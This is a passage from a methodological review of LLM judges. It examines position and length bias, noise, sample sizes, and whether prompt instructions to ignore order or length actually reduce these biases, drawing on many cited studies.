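$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - q}{1 - 2q}$$

If noise flips 5% of verdicts in both orders, a true signed score of 0.10 will appear as 0.09. Noise therefore makes a judge look both less consistent and less biased. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each pair of summaries five times and found that it was about 97% self-consistent even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. At temperature 0.7, self-consistency fell to about 93% or 95%, depending on the order of the summaries.

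The correction treats every pair as equally noisy, which is unrealistic. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 pairs, while more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority on another 8. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses between runs, so the 13.6% probably includes some position bias as well as noise.

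A very high conflict rate can rule out noise without any repeated runs. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, note that if a judge picks its preferred response with probability $p$ regardless of order, the two verdicts will conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability $q$, the rate is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. Of the four judges they tested, Gemma's verdicts conflicted on 78.8% of pairs and Yi's on 53.4%. Under the second formula, Gemma would have to choose the first slot about 88% of the time to reach its rate.

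Noise alone probably doesn't explain the conflict rates of Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%), although it could produce rates that high. Across all four judges, 77.8% of verdicts went to the first slot. If Llama's and Qwen's conflicts had been pure noise, they would have split evenly between the slots, and the first slot's overall share could not have been much above 67%.

### How a better score can mislead

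An instruction can make a judge more consistent without making it better. Telling it to choose the response with more commas could do this. Studies should therefore report consistency alongside accuracy on pairs with a known answer. There are two ways to measure that accuracy. Wei and colleagues prefer to count a pair as correct only when the judge is right in both orders. Random choice then scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first slot scores zero. The other way is to score one of the two verdicts, chosen at random, which gives both judges 50%.

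Ties can hide position bias, as they did with Mistral-7B on JudgeBench. Shi and colleagues count a tie in both answer orders as consistent, so an instruction to be impartial may raise a judge's consistency score only by making it choose a winner less often.

Different responses of similar quality, with no tie option, are a harder test of position bias than two identical responses. Any preference between identical responses must come from position, but a tie is the obvious answer. Soumik's judges had position bias scores of at most 0.04 on identical responses with ties allowed. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o called a tie in about 4% of single verdicts. When Soumik ran both orders and recorded every disagreement as a tie, the share rose to 21%, so roughly one pair in six had conflicting verdicts. Some of those conflicts are noise, but the test on identical responses would have missed all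 of them.

Invalid outputs can also distort the results. On DevBench, Gemini-1.5-flash had a consistency of 92%, the highest of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested, but 96% of its judgments had failed. A longer instruction could make a judge look less biased if it caused formatting errors that removed difficult pairs from the calculation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made errors visible by listing them in their position bias table, next to consistency and the shares of pairs that favoured each slot.

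The order of responses in the test set also matters. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, reports that an earlier version, since withdrawn, always showed the correct response first. A judge that always chose A was therefore indistinguishable from a perfect one. The new version shows each pair in both orders.

### How many pairs a test needs

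Suppose the conflict rate is 20% without an instruction and the instruction lowers it to 15%. If the two conditions use different pairs, the number of pairs needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Smaller effects need far more data, about 6,000 pairs in each condition for a fall from 20% to 18%.

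Using the same pairs in both conditions helps because the difficulty of each pair cancels out. Only pairs whose status changes are informative. If the instruction resolved the conflict in 10% of pairs and created one in 5%, the conflict rate would fall by five points, and about 470 pairs would be enough to detect this. If the shares were 7.5% and 2.5%, about 310 pairs would be enough to detect the same fall.

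The larger design has two conditions, each with 900 pairs judged in both orders, for a total of 3,600 verdicts. These would cost less than $15 at the prices Lushtaku and colleagues paid.

These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, but test sets often reuse questions. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Shi and colleagues obtained 2,400 pairs from them by comparing the answers of 30 models with those of one baseline. If a question makes the judge unusually sensitive to order, it may do so in all 30 pairs, so the set holds less information than 2,400 independent pairs would. Judges may not be independent either. The 25 judges in JudgeSense come from eight developers, one of which made seven of them. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, their standard errors grew by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6.

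Yin and colleagues report three different consistency figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in three separate tables, under nominally the same method. The figures are 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%, each based on 500 pairs at temperature 0. The spread is equivalent to seven pairs, so a one-point gain from a new instruction would mean little.

### Rewording alone changes verdicts

Adding a sentence about the order of the responses changes both what the prompt asks for and its wording. To attribute an effect to the sentence's meaning, an experimenter has to show that the sentence does more than a change of wording alone would.

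Wei and colleagues collected prompts that researchers had used in 2023 and 2024 to compare language models. They tested three OpenAI models with eight prompts on summaries of Reddit posts and ten on chatbot conversations, using 1,000 pairs for each task. The prompt had a large effect on accuracy. Some combinations of model and prompt were right in both orders of the two responses less than 20% of the time, which is worse than random choice, and none reached 70%. The same model could favour the first slot under one prompt and the second under another, so they treat the model and its prompt together as the judge. They corrected for random flips, but the prompts also differed in their criteria and in the explanation they requested, which may explain some of these differences.

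Yagubyan tried two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Two models judged ten pairs of responses 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair, even though both prompts ask for impartiality. But a majority can also change by chance when the responses are close, and the experiment did not compare two batches with the same prompt to measure how often this happens.

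JudgeSense includes that comparison. Its 880 items cover four tasks, and each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The judge answers each version twice. The researchers calculate how often it gives the same answer to both wordings, and subtract how often it gives the same answer to one wording repeated:

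$$\Delta JSS = JSS_{para} - JSS_{rep}$$

A negative result means that rewording the prompt changes more verdicts than repeating it does. On average, agreement fell by 4.5 percentage points when judges chose the better of two chatbot responses, 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages, and 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true. It fell by 18.1 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5, largely because a five-point scale leaves more room for small changes. Judges also differed widely, with Gemma 4 31B losing 0.4 points on chatbot responses and Llama 4 Scout losing 13.1.

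Some effect is expected, since any two prompts that produce even slightly different probabilities will give a negative result with enough data. The researchers therefore set two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, evidence of a loss above this threshold remained for statements and summaries, but not for the two pairwise tasks. No independent raters checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

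Noise can make a judge look insensitive to wording, because a judge that already disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, changing the wording lowered its agreement on chatbot responses by 8.1 points. When they ran it through an agent program, the drop was only 1.2 points, but the judge was less consistent. Its agreement with itself had fallen from 96.5% to 88.1%, and its agreement across wordings had fallen too. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from cases where self-agreement is below 90%.

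JudgeSense counts changed verdicts, but that number doesn't measure a change in bias. If rewording moved 5% of verdicts towards the first slot and another 5% towards the second, the position bias would stay the same. But a single rewording may move more verdicts towards one slot than the other, as the changing slot preferences in Wei and colleagues' experiment suggest. A test that adds one sentence to one prompt cannot show whether such a shift comes from the sentence's meaning or just from the change in wording, however many pairs it uses.

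A better test would use several versions of the prompt, each run with and without the instruction. It could also include a control sentence of similar length but unrelated to bias, such as a reminder that the responses are in English. If the signed score fell by 0.05 with the sentence about order and by 0.04 with the reminder about English, the content of the sentence about order would explain little of the drop.

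## Does telling the judge to ignore order reduce position bias?

Researchers have often found position bias in judges whose prompts forbid it, but few have measured the instruction's effect. The results so far give little reason to think that a short sentence about order helps, and in one set of tests it made the bias worse.

### Position bias in judges that have the instruction

In the best-known example, from 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT's, using the Vicuna template, which tells the judge not to let order affect its judgment. Swapping the order of the answers changed the result on 37 of the 80 questions when GPT-4 was the judge, and on 66 when ChatGPT was.

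The order of the answers was enough to decide whether Vicuna or ChatGPT won. As judge, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on 51% of the questions when it came first and on 24% when it came second. ChatGPT, judging its own answers against Vicuna's, had a much stronger bias towards the second answer. It preferred Vicuna's answer on 2.5% of the questions when it came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

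The researchers also compared Vicuna with a weaker chatbot, Alpaca-13B. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 92.5% of the 80 questions in either position, and swapping the answers changed the result on only 4. With ChatGPT as the judge, the result still changed on 42. The template was the same, so GPT-4's drop from 37 to 4 must come from the answers. GPT-4's scores support this, since its results were unstable when it scored two answers within a point of each other and fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. A team that had tested the template only on Vicuna and Alpaca might have concluded that the sentence about order works.

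However, the Vicuna template is not a very fair test of the instruction, because its sentence about order applies only to the explanation, which the judge writes after the scores. The sentence could still affect the scores, since the judge receives the whole prompt before it writes anything.

When Wang, Li and colleagues put the explanation first, the sentence about order moved with it, and both GPT-4 and ChatGPT agreed with human raters more often. This made the judges more accurate, but some position bias probably remained. With the explanation first and six calls in total, GPT-4 agreed with people 62.5% of the time when it judged three times in each order, and 60.9% when it judged six times in one order. ChatGPT's gain was about twice as large. On 80 questions, these differences amount to one to three answers, so they are only weak evidence that bias remained.

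Other experiments suggest that writing an explanation first can even make a judge more sensitive to order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that very large disagreements between the two orders were less common when judges did not write out their reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* reports that, on the LLMBar test set, GPT-4 chose the same response in both orders 91.8% of the time when it answered directly and 88.3% when it reasoned first. Its accuracy also fell, from 83.7% to 80.2%.

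Newer judges also show position bias when their prompts forbid it. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* (2025) reports tests by Mercer, the developer of pairwiseLLM, a software package that uses language models to compare pieces of student writing. Mercer tried five prompt templates on 15 model configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each judge compared all 190 pairs of 20 short texts in both orders and could not declare a tie.

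All five templates mention order, but they handle it differently. One tells the judge to ignore it. Another tells the judge to mentally shuffle the texts and ask whether Sample 1 would still be better if it had come second. A third explains that the order is arbitrary and ends by telling the judge to check that its choice reflects the content. Across the 75 combinations of template and configuration, consistency ranged from 77% to 95%, averaging about 89%. The first slot received 38% to 58% of the verdicts, averaging about 47%.

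Those shares are close to 50% mostly because each consistent pair gives one verdict to each slot. The bias is clearer in the pairs with conflicting verdicts. With one template, GPT-4o was consistent on 159 pairs and gave conflicting verdicts on 31. The first slot won 159 verdicts, one for each consistent pair, so the second slot must have won both verdicts on all 31 conflicting pairs. Noise would have split those pairs roughly evenly between the slots. The template warns the judge not to "default to the first sample read", but GPT-4o was favoring the second.

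The same arithmetic for all 75 combinations gives about 1,600 conflicts, and the second slot won roughly four-fifths of them. The published significance test, which treats all 380 verdicts as independent, detects a bias in only 25 of the 75 combinations. It misses Claude Haiku 4.5 with one template, for example, where the second slot won all 12 conflicts. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 tries.

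More elaborate instructions did not clearly do better. The template that simply says to ignore the order had an average consistency of 87%, and the other four each had about 89%. But that template also differs in having the judge look for faults instead of strengths, which could easily explain the two-point gap. The wording sometimes affected which slot a judge favoured. DeepSeek-V3 chose the first slot 56% of the time with the template about mental shuffling and 45% with the one that calls the order arbitrary.

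The pairwiseLLM tests cannot show how consistent these judges would have been without the instruction, because all the templates mention order. The original MT-Bench tests, in which Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first response, have the same limitation.

### Tests with and without the instruction

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, but it tests the order of score descriptions rather than the order of two answers. Its judges graded one text at a time by choosing from five descriptions, one for each score from 1 to 5. The researchers used ten orders of the descriptions, with each score appearing twice in every position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B,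 a small open model from OpenAI, favoured the first position, choosing it 28% of the time.

To separate position from everything else that affects the score, the researchers fitted this model to the verdicts:

$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_{\ell} + \alpha_{s}$$

Here $u$ is the appeal of score $\ell$ for text $i$ when the score's description is in position $s$. It has three parts: how well the score fits the text ($\gamma$), how readily the judge gives that score in general ($\beta$), and a bonus for the position ($\alpha$). The measure of bias is the standard deviation of the five position bonuses, which would be zero for an unbiased judge.

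The average was 0.377 with the ordinary prompt and 0.373, about 1% lower, with the instruction to ignore the order of the options. Moving an option to a position whose bonus is one standard deviation higher therefore multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 1.46 with the ordinary prompt and 1.45 with the instruction.

They tried four other changes to the prompt as well:

| Change to the prompt | Position bias relative to the ordinary prompt |
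|---|---|
| Present the score descriptions as prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Show the judge the score it gave with the options in the usual order, then ask again | 0.94 |
| Have the judge check the options step by step | 0.92 |
| Add two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

Rewriting the list as prose with the same content changed the bias far more than telling the judge to ignore order did. The worked examples helped most, perhaps because they give the judge something to compare the text with, but none of the changes removed the bias.

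These are averages over twelve combinations of judge and dataset, so the instruction may have helped some judges and harmed others. The judges also chose among five short score descriptions, whereas a pairwise judge chooses between two responses that may each be hundreds of words long. Both tasks involve picking an option from a list, so the result makes it less likely that the instruction works for response pairs, but the test did not measure that.

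The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested the instruction on choices between two options. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, its engineer James Padolsey reports that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", telling the judge to "avoid any position biases" increased the share of verdicts for the second option by more than five percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, the judge chose option A only 26.6% of the time after the instruction was added.

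The judge may be overcorrecting, treating the instruction to avoid position bias as a warning against the first option and marking that option down. But the result could also have little to do with what the instruction means. In the same tests, small changes to the wording or labels moved the preference by 5 to 10 points or more, so adding almost any sentence might have had an effect this large.

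Part of the apparent preference for the second option was probably a preference for the letter B. When Padolsey replaced the letters with labels that have no natural order, such as "ID_123", the preference shrank by 4 to 7 percentage points. If it started at 61%, this would leave it at 54% to 57%. The instruction mentions only position, but with both biases present, it is hard to say whether it increased the position bias or the label bias.

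Padolsey's essay gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the comparison. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 independent verdicts in each condition. The tests are a good reason to check whether the instruction backfires, but they don't reliably predict the size of the effect.

In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction much closer to the MT-Bench prompt. They used that prompt's sentences about order, length and objectivity almost word for word, plus one against favouring certain option labels. Their six judges ranged from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, and the response pairs came from three benchmarks, including MT-Bench and RewardBench. They also swapped the labels separately from the positions to distinguish label bias from position bias.

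The researchers used the instruction as one of the baselines for their own method, which adjusts the probabilities that the judge gives to the two labels. They report that their method reduced the bias more than the baselines did. The instruction therefore left some bias, but this comparison does not show whether it was better than no instruction. Because the judges received all the sentences together, any effect could also have come from the sentences about labels or length, not only the one about order.

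The LLMBar experiments tested a still broader intervention. GPT-4 judged the same response pairs with and without a list of general rules for judging. With the rules, it chose the same response in both orders on 389 of 419 pairs, up from 382. Its consistency improved on three of the five groups of pairs and got worse on the other two. Average accuracy rose much more, from 77.2% to 83.7%. Better criteria, such as whether a response carries out the instruction, apparently helped GPT-4 find the right response without making it much less sensitive to position.

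None of these experiments adds only the sentence about order to several versions of a pairwise prompt and reports the effect with a margin of error. Until one does, it is best to treat the sentence as untested. A team that wants to rely on it can run a swap test with and without it, using the judge and labels it plans to use.

### How large is position bias in recent judges?

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Twelve judges compared each pair in both orders on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, and could declare ties. The researchers report the signed bias score, counting each tie as 0.

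The average over all the judges was +0.14. If a tie counts as half a win, this means that moving a response from the second slot to the first raises its win rate by 14 percentage points, which is within Roitman's range of 10 to 15 points. But the judges varied widely: the score was +0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and −0.07 for GPT-5.

The five judges that agreed best with human raters on individual verdicts were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their bias scores were all between −0.07 and +0.01. The other seven averaged about +0.25, so the weaker judges account for all of the overall bias toward the first slot. All five of the better judges were more than a year old when the benchmark came out in November 2026, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest models now available.

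A model can score near zero even when order affects its verdicts. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, but swapping the responses changed 32% of its verdicts. On about 11% of comparisons, it chose the same slot both times, favouring the two slots almost equally. On the other 21%, it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Some of these changes must be noise, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. Swapping changed about 13% of the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

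Mikhailov and colleagues used one prompt per language, so their scores measure position bias under those prompts but not the effect of any sentence in them.

### Why do the estimates disagree?

The table puts several results on the same scale. Positive scores mean a preference for the first slot.

| Study | Pairs | Ties | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Identical responses | Allowed | At most 0.04 |
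| Mikhailov and colleagues | Chatbot responses in seven languages | Allowed | −0.07 to +0.48 |
| pairwiseLLM | Short texts of very different quality | Not allowed | −0.23 to +0.15 |
| Awuni and colleagues | Responses from four families of open models | Allowed but rare | About +0.6 |

The choice of judge explains much of the spread. The models that Awuni and colleagues tested, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and they reversed their verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order changed. In the PRIMEAPE results, the judges differ widely although they compared the same set of pairs. (The comparison is not perfect, because the three judges that most often gave unreadable answers had valid verdicts in both orders for only 55% to 65% of comparisons.)

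Judges also differ in which position they favour, so an instruction that makes the first response less attractive would help some and harm others. It would reduce bias in Qwen2.5-7B but increase it in GPT-5, and probably also in most of the judges in the pairwiseLLM tests, which already favoured the second response. To help all of these judges, an instruction would have to make each one ignore position, which is much harder than shifting its verdicts in one direction.

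Position bias also depends on how close the two texts are in quality, as GPT-4's results on Vicuna and Alpaca showed. Xu and colleagues report that a difference in length had no such effect in Shi and colleagues' tests. The pairwiseLLM texts range from three very simple sentences to a dense paragraph about assessment theory, so many of the pairs are easy to judge. This helps explain how the judges were consistent on 89% of the pairs even though they couldn't call a tie.

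Identical responses are at the other extreme, but a tie is the obvious answer for them. The near-zero scores of Soumik's judges therefore do not show how those judges would treat two different responses of equal quality.

GPT-5 scored −0.07 in PRIMEAPE, while its successor GPT-5.1 scored between −0.05 and −0.20 in the pairwiseLLM tests. The tie option may also explain part of this difference, since only the PRIMEAPE judges could declare a tie. However, the models, prompts and texts also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of ties.

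Within PRIMEAPE, the average bias score was +0.20 when judges assessed relevance and +0.06 when they assessed naturalness. It was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, compared with +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language itself may not explain this difference, because the English part of the benchmark has many extra questions and the human raters called far more ties in some languages than in others.

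A recent result from Yagubyan, who allowed ties, is hard to compare with these. Yagubyan reports that the first response won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's 50 runs on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%). For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 pairs (59%), which could easily be due to chance. With so few pairs, even the 72% is compatible with a true share from about 54% to 85%.

Taking the majority verdict for each pair also exaggerates small preferences. If a judge chose the first response 55% of the time on every pair, with no ties, the first response would win a majority of 50 runs on about 71% of pairs, but the signed score for single verdicts would be only 0.10. This example does not explain Yagubyan's result, because most of those pairs had much more stable verdicts. It does show why a share of majorities should not be read as a share of verdicts.

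A more serious problem with the 72% is that the paper defines "Response A" inconsistently. It describes Response A as the response the judge saw first, but also says that Response A came from GPT-4o-mini, Response B came from the larger GPT-4o, and the order was random in each run. If the letters refer to the models, GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own answers. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. Even a perfectly effective instruction to ignore order probably would not reduce that part.

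## Does telling the judge to ignore length reduce length bias?

LLM judges often favour longer responses more than people do, even when their prompts forbid it. In a small test from 2023, asking the judge to value conciseness moved its overall results closer to those of human raters but did not make individual verdicts more accurate. Length, unlike order, is also often related to quality, which is a further problem for instructions about length.

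### When should length count?

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle with vinegar. The short response is "Boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then pour it out." Extra words could make it better or worse.

A longer response might only reword the directions. It might add a useful step, such as boiling plain water afterwards so the tea doesn't taste of vinegar. Or it might add that step even though the user asked for a single sentence.

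The table shows which response would win if a judge followed each rule literally.

| Rule | Repeated directions | Useful extra step | User asked for one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Short | Long | Short |
| Prefer the longer response | Long | Long | Long |
| Prefer the shorter response | Short | Short | Short |
| Ignore length | Tie | Long | Long |
| Penalise unnecessary length | Short | Long | Short |

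A judge that ignores length completely cannot penalise padding. It also cannot enforce a user's request for brevity, even though the MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to prefer the assistant that follows the user's instructions better.

The same prompt lists depth and level of detail among its criteria. A judge could follow both these criteria and the instruction to ignore length by counting useful points instead of words. But then the instruction only reminds the judge to apply the criteria properly, and doesn't help it decide which points are useful.

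"Penalise unnecessary length" gives the right verdict in all three cases, but only if the judge knows what is necessary. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, had to settle this question to measure how much chatbots ramble. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "Paris". They then counted the excess characters in a chatbot's response:

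$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ L - B)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response and $B$ is the length of the minimal answer. The researchers revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. The remaining prompts were mostly requests for simple facts, one-line commands and messages too vague to answer. A travel blog post has no minimal answer of this kind, so a judge told to penalise unnecessary length has to make its own decision about what is unnecessary.

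Longer responses also tend to contain more information, which people often want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, model the quality $Q$ that a judge sees in a response as

$$Q \propto D + H$$

where $D$ stands for features that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and $H$ for the amount of information. The sum is an assumption, but it leads to a useful experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered versions, so a win rate of 50% would mean no preference.

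Pasting the same answer three times brought its win rate below 50%, and answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse, so GPT-4 was not simply rewarding word count. Asking for comprehensive answers produced a 66% win rate, compared with 16% for answers limited to the most crucial points.

Human raters gave similar results, with 62% for the comprehensive answers and 11% for the concise ones. They liked the concise answers even less than GPT-4 did. An instruction that made GPT-4 indifferent between the concise and ordinary answers would have made it agree less with the human raters.

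On some questions, people prefer the shorter answer. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose one about a third as long. How much length should count depends on the question, and a fixed sentence in the prompt cannot adjust for that.

### Can judges resist padding?

Padding is the clearest test of length bias because it adds words but no information. For their 2023 "repetitive list" test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items and put the new versions in front of the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

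Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded version of 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 chose it for 2 (8.7%). The judges apparently had the default MT-Bench prompt, which tells them not to let length influence them. If so, the instruction did not prevent this in the two weaker models. GPT-4 may have done well because of the instruction or because it could recognise a repeated list anyway. A run without the instruction would have distinguished these explanations.

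With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Its success is still notable because it wrote the padding itself, so any preference for its own style would have made it fail more often. Gu and colleagues point out that lengthening a response can also change its fluency or style, so the judge in tests like this may be reacting to those changes rather than to length.

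These models are long out of date, but newer ones still show the bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 prompted or specially trained judges on pairs where people had chosen the better response. They had a language model shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one, then measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

The share of correct verdicts lost ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J, a specially trained judge. General accuracy predicted this loss poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini both judged about 89% of the original pairs correctly, but o4-mini then lost 31% of its correct verdicts, almost three times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share.

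Some of these verdict changes may have been reasonable, since shortening the better response can remove something useful. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 291 pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference. But if Gemini also has a length bias, this filter would remove some of the pairs that best reveal the bias. A few verdicts would probably have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

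In Soumik's tests, most of the five judges also favoured padded responses, although Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly against them. Both experiments show that judges still differ widely in how they respond to length, but neither shows what effect telling them to ignore it would have.

### Do judges like length more than people do?

Outside such tests, the longer response usually differs in content too, so researchers often compare the judge with human raters.

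Wei and colleagues found that telling the judge to ignore length reduced length bias in all 54 combinations of model and prompt they tested. The reduction was larger for chatbot conversations than for summaries. It was no smaller in the more accurate judges, although those judges had less position bias.

Some of the prompts told the judge not to let length influence it. One of these added that a detailed response is "only helpful when it always focuses on the question". The bias therefore persisted even when the prompt included both the instruction and an explanation of when detail is useful. But the prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction may still have reduced the bias.

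Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that LLM judges agreed with people less often when people preferred the shorter response. They warn that an average over all pairs can hide how the bias varies with the difference in length between the two responses.

In more recent results from Mikhailov and colleagues, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was practically zero when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but it was 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other.

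The gap also depended on the criterion. It was 6.5 points when judges assessed how natural a response sounded and 1.4 points when they assessed its relevance. Judges may disregard length more easily when the criterion is more definite.

However, comparisons with human raters can exaggerate length bias. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 65% of pairs, and a human rater picks the worse response 16% of the time, whatever its length. The rater will choose the longer response in

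$$0.65 \times 0.84 + 0.35 \times 0.16 \approx 60\%$$

of pairs. A perfect judge will choose it in 65%. That is almost exactly the gap that Mikhailov and colleagues found, and this judge has no length bias at all.

Wei and colleagues' measure has the same problem. The perfect judge would agree with the rater on 91% of the pairs where the rater chose the longer response, but on only 74% of the others, because the rater is wrong more often on those. That gap would give the judge a length bias score of 0.17.

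Real judges also make random mistakes, which pull their share back towards 50%, so human error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, especially for the weaker judges. But human error does make padding tests better evidence of bias, since padding adds no information that could improve a response.

### Asking for conciseness instead

The most direct test of a length-related instruction comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, a method for training a language model directly on people's preferences. To evaluate DPO, the researchers had GPT-4 compare summaries of Reddit posts. They noticed that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they tried a second prompt.

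The first prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The second added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and stated that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The prompts were otherwise identical, including the request for a one-sentence comparison before the verdict.

They tested both prompts by comparing three sets of summaries with those of a model trained with reinforcement learning and sampled at temperature 0. The third set came from the same model at a higher temperature. The table shows how often each set won and how often GPT-4 agreed with people on individual verdicts.

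| Summaries from | Wins, simple prompt | Wins, concise prompt | Wins, human raters | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% | 70% | 67% |
| Supervised training only | 27% | 32% | 43% | 77% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, very random output | 13% | 12% | 17% | 86% | 85% |

With the concise prompt, GPT-4's win rates were closer to the human win rates in two of the three comparisons. The average gap fell from about 10 percentage points to 7. The concise prompt also changed the winner in the DPO comparison from the rival model to DPO.

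But GPT-4's agreement with people on individual verdicts did not improve, averaging 78% with the simple prompt and 77% with the concise one. A judge can get closer to the right totals while making just as many mistakes, if more of those mistakes cancel out. That may be enough to rank two models, but a developer who uses the verdicts to train a model needs the individual ones to be right.

The human results come from only 122 to 272 respondents per comparison, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. The new wording also penalises irrelevant details, which even a short summary can contain, so its effect on the win rates does not measure a change in length bias alone.

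Wei and colleagues later used the same concise prompt with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and all three still favoured longer responses more than human raters did. Noise in the human preferences can produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that the prompt left some bias.

It is unclear whether, or by how much, the MT-Bench sentence on length reduces length bias, because none of these experiments tests a pairwise judge with and without it. The tests of CalibraEval included the sentence, but alongside other instructions, and to reduce the judge's preference for one option label over another. Yin and colleagues compared a longer warning about verbosity with a standard prompt, but on maths problems, where the judge can check the final answer.

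Conciseness is a natural criterion for summaries, which are supposed to be short, but a less obvious one for tutorials or stories. A team that wants to use it for other kinds of text could define it by what the reader needs, for example by telling the judge to mark down repetition and off-topic material but not relevant detail.

Roitman also suggests cutting both responses to a fixed length before judging. This removes much of the difference in length, but a long response may lose its conclusion while a short one stays complete. All five of Soumik's judges could recognise a complete response when the alternative was truncated, so they would probably penalise the longer response for its missing text. One of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tested tells the judge not to choose a response "purely because it is not cut off", but a judge that followed this instruction would still not know what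 the missing text contained.

### Can a judge overcorrect towards short answers?

An instruction to penalise length could make a judge prefer answers that leave out necessary steps. Padding tests cannot detect this, because a judge that always picked the shorter response would get a perfect score on Zheng and colleagues' test and do about as well on Zhou and colleagues' rewritten pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues' results show no obvious sign that their concise prompt overcorrects, but they do not separate out the pairs in which the longer summary was better. A test for overcorrection would need such pairs as well as padded ones. Soumik's design comes close, since it compares original responses with padded versions and complete responses with truncated ones. A good instruction would make the judge less likely to choose padding without making it more likely to choose a truncated response. Pairs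 in which the user asks for brevity would show whether the judge still considers length when it should.

The risk also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 already slightly disfavoured padded responses, so an instruction to penalise length might make it overcorrect, while the same instruction could help a judge that favours them. The right strength of instruction may also differ between languages. In Mikhailov and colleagues' results, judges favoured longer responses 7.5 to 8.9 points more often than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but 2.8 points less often in Hindi. The Hindi gap disappeared when the researchers excluded the three judges with the most unreadable verdicts, so in Hindi there was little excess preference for length to correct.

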